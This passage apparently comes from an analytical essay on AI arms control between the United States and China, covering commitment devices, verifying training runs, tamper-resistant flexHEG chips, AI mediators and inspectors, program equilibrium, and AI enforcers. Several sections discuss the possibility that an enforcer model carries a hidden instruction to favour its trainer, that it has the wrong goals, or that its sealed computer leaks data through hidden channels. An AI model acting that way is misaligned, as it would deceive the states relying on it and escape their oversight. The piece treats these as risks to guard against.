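Intentions may also change, which they call the type shift problem. Chinese leaders might trust the current American president and still worry about the next one, or about what the same president would want once nothing stood in the way. Their model gives a simple rule for how much of this doubt a rival can tolerate. Let c be what the rival would lose in a preventive war, V what it would lose if the stronger state subjugated it, and p the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive before it gains a decisive advantage. The rival keeps the peace only if

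p ≤ c/V

If subjugation would be four times as bad as war, the rival attacks once p is above 25 per cent. If each of the next three elections had a 10 per cent chance of turning a restrained government into a lastingly aggressive one, p would be about 27 per cent, and the rival would attack even though it trusted the government in office.

### Making a promise expensive to break

Patell and Guest sort the possible remedies by when a state pays for them.

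| Remedy | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that voters and allies would remember |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops in a crisis |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a military base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Leaving money or chips with a third party |
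| Foreclosure guarantee | It gives up the option altogether | Weapons that cannot fire first |

Sunk costs can make a threat more believable, because a bluffing government may not want to pay to mobilise its troops, but they work badly for promises of restraint. Suppose a decisive advantage is worth an extra 100 to an aggressive government and nothing extra to a restrained one, and a preventive war would cost either of them 10. The restrained government would pay up to 10 to avoid the war. The aggressive government would pay up to 110, because it expects to collect the 100 later. The payment would therefore not reassure China, and spreading the same cost over several years would not help.

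In this example, a penalty for breaking the promise can work only if it is at least 100. Ordinary penalties are probably much too small. American voters might not punish a president who broke a promise to an adversary and made the country richer, and foreign governments would have few ways left to punish the United States. Patell and Guest think reputation would still matter somewhat, since American leaders might prefer an admired country to a tyrannical one.

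A refundable deposit is more promising because a restrained government gets everything back, so it can afford a large one. But if the refund comes on a fixed date, an aggressive government can wait for the money and then attack. Patell and Guest suggest depositing chips instead. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely for as long as it likes. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. The United States might be able to retake the chips by force, but it would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time.

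A machine could also impose the penalty. For example, it might cut the power to American military data centres if it detected an American first strike. Patell and Guest compare this to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to stop them. The sanctions did formally return in September 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. A machine would not depend on governments to carry out the penalty, as automatic sanctions do, but a false alarm could then cripple a country that had kept the agreement.

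### Giving up the option

In the 1980s, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons with built-in limits on attack, such as an interceptor that works only after an enemy has fired. The shield has to determine who started the war, and both its owner and the enemy have reasons to fool it. A geographical limit would be easier to build, because a missile that disables itself on entering Chinese airspace only has to track its own location. But China would still need to know that the United States had no missiles without the limit.

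A state could also build AI that lacked the abilities needed to subjugate others, or that refused to use them. But developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and a rival could not easily check whether they had succeeded. Ordinary scientific research might also produce dangerous weapons without anyone asking for them, and the AI might help build a successor without the same limits. In the intelligence explosion that Shulman and Armstrong (2011) discuss, those limits might have to survive many generations of AI in a short time.

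If China were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it, only an enormous penalty or a working foreclosure guarantee could reassure it, and nobody knows how to provide either. If China is uncertain, much weaker measures might be enough. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would gain it if it is possible, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then subjugate China. The overall chance of subjugation is 12.5 per cent. If subjugation would be ten times as bad as war, they should attack when that chance is above 10 per cent, as it is here. If American promises halved the chance that the United States would use its advantage to subjugate China, the overall chance would fall to about 6 per cent and they should wait. But if they were sure that a decisive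 advantage was possible and that the United States would gain it, the same promises would reduce the overall chance only from 50 to 25 per cent, and they should still attack.

Modest steps are therefore worth more while the future is unclear. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that describe how developers want their AI to behave. Congress could also demand more say over first strikes and covert operations, but it would have to word the requirement carefully. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an attack by AI might meet neither condition. Announcing special rules for AI weapons could also backfire, because Beijing might infer that Washington expected to have such weapons soon.

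### What inspectors could see

Some critics think China would sign an agreement only in order to break it. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, argue that courts would make American companies obey while the Communist Party made sure that Chinese ones did not. They compare this to Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles. Their claim about Beijing's intentions is hard to test, but the Soviet Union did run a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which provided for no routine inspections. The criticism applies much more strongly to an agreement that relies on each country to police itself than to one that both sides can check. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) points out that whether an agreement is politically possible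 can depend on whether states can verify it.

Chips are the easiest part to check, because only a few factories can make the best ones, and inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a data centre. Large data centres are also hard to hide. Checking what the chips are doing is harder. Under one proposal, a developer would save copies of a model throughout training, along with the data used between each copy and the next. Inspectors would then pick some of the stretches between copies at random, repeat the training, and check that they get the same result. If the developer had falsified 5 per cent of the stretches, repeating 60 of them would catch at least one false stretch about 95 per cent of the time.

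This method only covers training that the developer has declared. China would also have to be confident that there was no secret AI somewhere else, which is much harder to establish. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 Washington and Moscow's disagreement over a complete ban on nuclear tests came down to the number of inspections. The Soviet Union offered up to three a year on its territory, and the United States wanted at least seven. They never agreed. Later that year they banned tests in the air, in space and underwater, which each side could detect from outside, and left underground tests legal.

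An AI agreement might have to make a similar compromise and limit only what outsiders can see. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict both the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research. The limit on scale looks much easier to check, because training a large model takes many chips, while a few researchers can develop a better algorithm almost anywhere. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) acknowledges that harmless and dangerous AI work can be hard to tell apart, and that some verification methods may not work.

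### Guarantees built into chips

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would let states check what a chip was doing without seeing everything on it. In *Part III* of a series on the idea, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe an AI chip and a small "guarantee processor" inside a sealed, tamper-resistant case. The processor would monitor the chip's work and produce signed statements such as "this chip took part in no training run above the agreed size". It could also block forbidden work. If someone tried to open the case, the device would disable itself.

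Both countries would have to trust the device. They could adapt an existing security chip, but its designer might have hidden a weakness in it. They could instead design a new one together and make each side justify every choice. They could also put two processors in every device, one from each side, and stop the chip if their outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie imagine this raising the extra cost from perhaps 5 per cent of the chip's price to 10 per cent, which seems small compared with the cost of an arms race.

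They would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart one in every thousand finished devices for detailed tests. Inspectors would almost certainly find at least one compromised device if a state had tampered with 5,000, and would have a 63 per cent chance if it had tampered with 1,000. But smuggling a powerful model out of the system might take only one compromised device, and random tests would miss it 999 times in a thousand. FlexHEGs are therefore better at stopping a large secret training run than at stopping a leak.

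The technology is not ready. Companies already sell security modules, and open-source projects have designed others, but hardly any of their designers had to worry about a great power's intelligence agencies. Patell and Guest cite an estimate from June 2025 that flexHEGs might need several more years of development. Even once they were ready, older chips without them would remain in use. If the world's computing power doubled every year and every new chip had a flexHEG, the older chips would still provide half of the total after one year and an eighth after three.

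### Preserving the balance or preserving independence

Aarne and Petrie distinguish two guarantees that a weaker state might want from such a system. A balance-of-power guarantee would keep any state from getting too far ahead. A sovereignty guarantee would let one state pull ahead but prevent it from threatening the others' independence.

States could preserve the balance by limiting the size of training runs, but the limit would become less effective as algorithms improved. They could instead limit what AI systems can do, which would require tests that no developer could cheat. They could also share their best models, or give each bloc the power to switch off much of the others' AI. Aarne and Petrie compare this last option to a less explosive version of MAIM. More simply, states could limit their armed forces rather than their AI, for example by agreeing not to build huge fleets of drones.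 Rivals could see drone factories without inspecting any software, but the limit would not restrict cyberattacks.

To guarantee other states' sovereignty, the leader could promise not to develop anything that would undermine their nuclear deterrents. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 did part of this by limiting missile defences. The United States withdrew in 2002 because a new government wanted such defences, which is an example of the type shift problem. The treaty also covered a weapon that both sides could already imagine. To verify a promise not to develop unknown weapons, rivals would have to monitor the leader's whole research system.

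The leader would prefer a sovereignty guarantee, since it could then keep most of the benefits of its AI. The weaker state has good reason to insist early on a balance of power instead. If it accepts the guarantee and an unforeseen weapon appears ten years later, it will have far less power to demand a better deal. I think a sovereignty guarantee is most believable if the weaker state keeps a nuclear deterrent that it can protect by itself, because it then doesn't have to rely only on the leader's promise.

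### AI as mediator and inspector

AI might also make agreements easier to reach. Two governments could each test a forecasting system, then use it to predict the results of a war or a blockade, much like the shared simulations Kreps imagines. Each could also tell an AI mediator the worst terms it would accept, and the mediator would reveal only whether a deal was possible.

Even a perfect mediator would have trouble with lies. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each keep their own valuation secret, no procedure can generally guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy, because each has a reason to exaggerate. A mediator would do better if it could check what the two sides told it. In 1904 the Japanese could not show the Russians why they might win without giving away their plan. An AI that both trusted could have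 read the plan, reported only that Japan had about an even chance of winning, and erased its memory of it.

The same method could let inspectors catch cheating without learning the secrets Vaynman and Volpe worry about exposing. The two sides could build a sealed computer, both examine it, and load an AI inspector onto it. The inspector would study one side's code and training records, report "compliant" or "not compliant", and delete everything else. A year of daily answers could reveal at most 365 bits of information, about as much as 46 characters of ordinary text. A spy could hardly copy a model from so little information, unless the computer also leaked data through a hidden channel.

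Like the openness that Kreps wants, these tools do more about uncertainty than about the fear of a future shift in power.

### When programs can read each other

Inspection can be more useful if each side's decision depends on the results. Suppose two states each decide whether to hold back from superintelligence or race to build it. In the table, the first number is state A's payoff and the second is state B's.

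| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 8 |
| A races | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both race and get 3, although both would prefer the 5 they could have had by holding back.

Now suppose each state hands the decision to a computer program, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. State A installs a program that holds back if B's program is an exact copy of it, and races otherwise. If B installs the copy, both get 5. If B installs anything else, A races and B gets at most 3. Once both have installed it, neither state can gain by changing its own program, so holding back is now an equilibrium. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called this a "program equilibrium" in 2004.

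Peace that depends on exact copies is fragile, since one extra space in the code would start a race. Later researchers found programs that can cooperate without being identical. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Mihály Bárász, Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues studied programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other will cooperate. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even if different people wrote them. Caspar Oesterheld later described a simpler program. It usually simulates how the other program would treat it and then does the same, but occasionally it cooperates without checking, which keeps the two from simulating each other for ever.

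Real inspections would make mistakes. If they catch a cheating state with probability d, that state can expect 8(1 − d) + 3d, which is below 5 only if d is above 60 per cent. If inspections also wrongly flag an honest state 10 per cent of the time, d has to be at least 64 per cent. A more serious problem is that the gain from cheating grows with the power of AI. If racing alone were worth 20 instead of 8, inspections would have to catch at least 88 per cent of cheats, and if it were worth 100, 98 per cent.

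These figures also assume that the honest state can respond by racing and leave the cheat with only 3. It has to respond before the cheat gains a decisive advantage, because catching it after that achieves nothing, unless the programs themselves control the systems that would give a state the advantage. Even with inspection, both states may still end up racing, because A gains nothing by installing a conditional program if it expects B to race whatever happens.

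States are not programs, and nobody can read a large AI model the way a programmer reads a few lines of code. But two governments could easily confirm that they were running identical copies of a model by comparing a short digital fingerprint of each. They would then know that both copies would respond the same way to the same information. They would still have to prove that the model controlled their weapons or data centres, and that a president or general could not unplug it.

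### AI as enforcer

People may also be too slow to enforce an agreement. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, describes the argument that an intelligence explosion would happen too fast for people to deliberate at length or supervise it closely. An inspection committee that met once a month might learn of a violation too late to reverse it, while an AI that monitored every data centre could respond within seconds.

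AI could also help when governments' intentions change. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could preserve a detailed set of goals for a very long time. Governments change when leaders die or lose elections, but a digital system can keep exact copies of itself and correct any errors. They think that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution run by such AI and gave it the means to defend itself, it could follow its instructions for millions of years. A treaty written into those instructions would not depend on future leaders' good intentions.

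The closest practical version is a set of rules built into flexHEG chips. Major states would have to sign any change to the rules, and each version would expire after perhaps three months, so nobody could keep using an outdated one. This would prevent a state from leaving the agreement overnight, which it could do if the chips only reported their activity.

Aarne and Petrie nevertheless think an agreement based on reporting would often be more stable. Let W be the value of winning a race compared with keeping the agreement, D the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and P the chance that the first state to cheat wins the race. Cheating does not pay if

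W(1 − D)P < 1

With W at 1.5 and D at 10 per cent, P has to be below 74 per cent. In the earlier examples winning everything was worth twice an even share, so W is 2, and P then has to be below 56 per cent. The agreement would hold only if cheating first gave a state very little advantage. If leaders thought a race had a one in three chance of ending in catastrophe, the limit would rise to 75 per cent. If the first cheat were sure to win, D would have to be above 1 − 1/W, or 50 per cent with W at 2. (Aarne and Petrie print this condition as 1/W, which gives the same answer in this case but not in others.)

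When chips only report, the other side can start racing as soon as it learns of a violation, so P stays close to 50 per cent. Built-in rules could make P much higher, because a state that secretly found a way around them could race while its rival's chips were still restricted. Built-in rules look better only if a few hours of cheating could be decisive, which Aarne and Petrie consider implausible at present.

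### Whom to trust with the enforcer

An AI enforcer would be harder to check than a chip. Engineers can compare a sample chip with its design under a microscope, but no one can yet examine a large model and rule out a hidden instruction to favour the country that trained it. The two sides could train the enforcer together on data both had approved. Alternatively, each side could build its own, with enforcement only when the two systems agreed, but if they disagreed at a critical moment, the dispute would remain unresolved.

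An AI enforcer would also have to be safe. An AI that both countries trusted to watch their laboratories and switch off their data centres would be extremely dangerous if it had the wrong goals, and developers do not yet know how to ensure it has the right ones. Full enforcement by AI is therefore not safe until researchers have largely solved alignment. An AI inspector confined to a sealed computer is less risky because it can only answer yes or no, and each side could test it by planting violations. Counting chips, comparing fingerprints and repeating parts of a training run do not require anyone to trust an AI.

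AI inspection tools might also come too late. AI good enough to inspect a secret laboratory may be about as advanced as the AI that states are afraid of, and the leading state would have it first. That state would then be offering its rival an inspection system the rival could not fully understand. States therefore have good reason to start with simple methods that already work and add better ones later.

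Another reason to start early is that some deals are possible only while nobody knows how things will turn out, as *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026) argues. A homeowner and an insurer can both benefit from a contract before lightning strikes the house, but not afterwards. Two states with equal chances of winning a race are in a similar position. If the value each state places on its share of the prize rises with the square root of that share, each would prefer a guaranteed share of anything above a quarter to an even chance of getting everything. Once one state has won, it has no selfish reason to offer the loser even a quarter. So even if both states want an early deal, each still needs reason to believe that the other would honour it after winning.

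### Commitments as threats

A state can use the same devices to coerce others. In the prisoner's dilemma above, state A could install a program that races slightly less than 40 per cent of the time if B always holds back, and races every time if B does not. B would get a little over 3 on average by giving in, compared with 3 if both raced, so it should accept. A would get nearly 6.2. If both states installed such programs before seeing the other's, neither would meet the other's demand and both would race. Being able to make binding commitments may therefore encourage each government to commit first and demand too much.

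Patell and Guest also worry that if the United States could bind itself permanently, its adversaries might threaten war to extract promises it should not make. They suggest looking for mechanisms that work only for reasonable demands, such as respect for other countries' sovereignty. A missile that cannot cross a border might be one such mechanism, but a deposit of chips could back almost any promise.

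Built-in rules on chips would create another opportunity for blackmail. If every major state had to sign each new version, any of them could refuse until the others met its demands, while the world's AI chips approached their expiry date. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a smaller number of states extend the old rules. But if one signature were enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Requiring a majority would prevent this, but with only three major powers, any two could join forces against the third.
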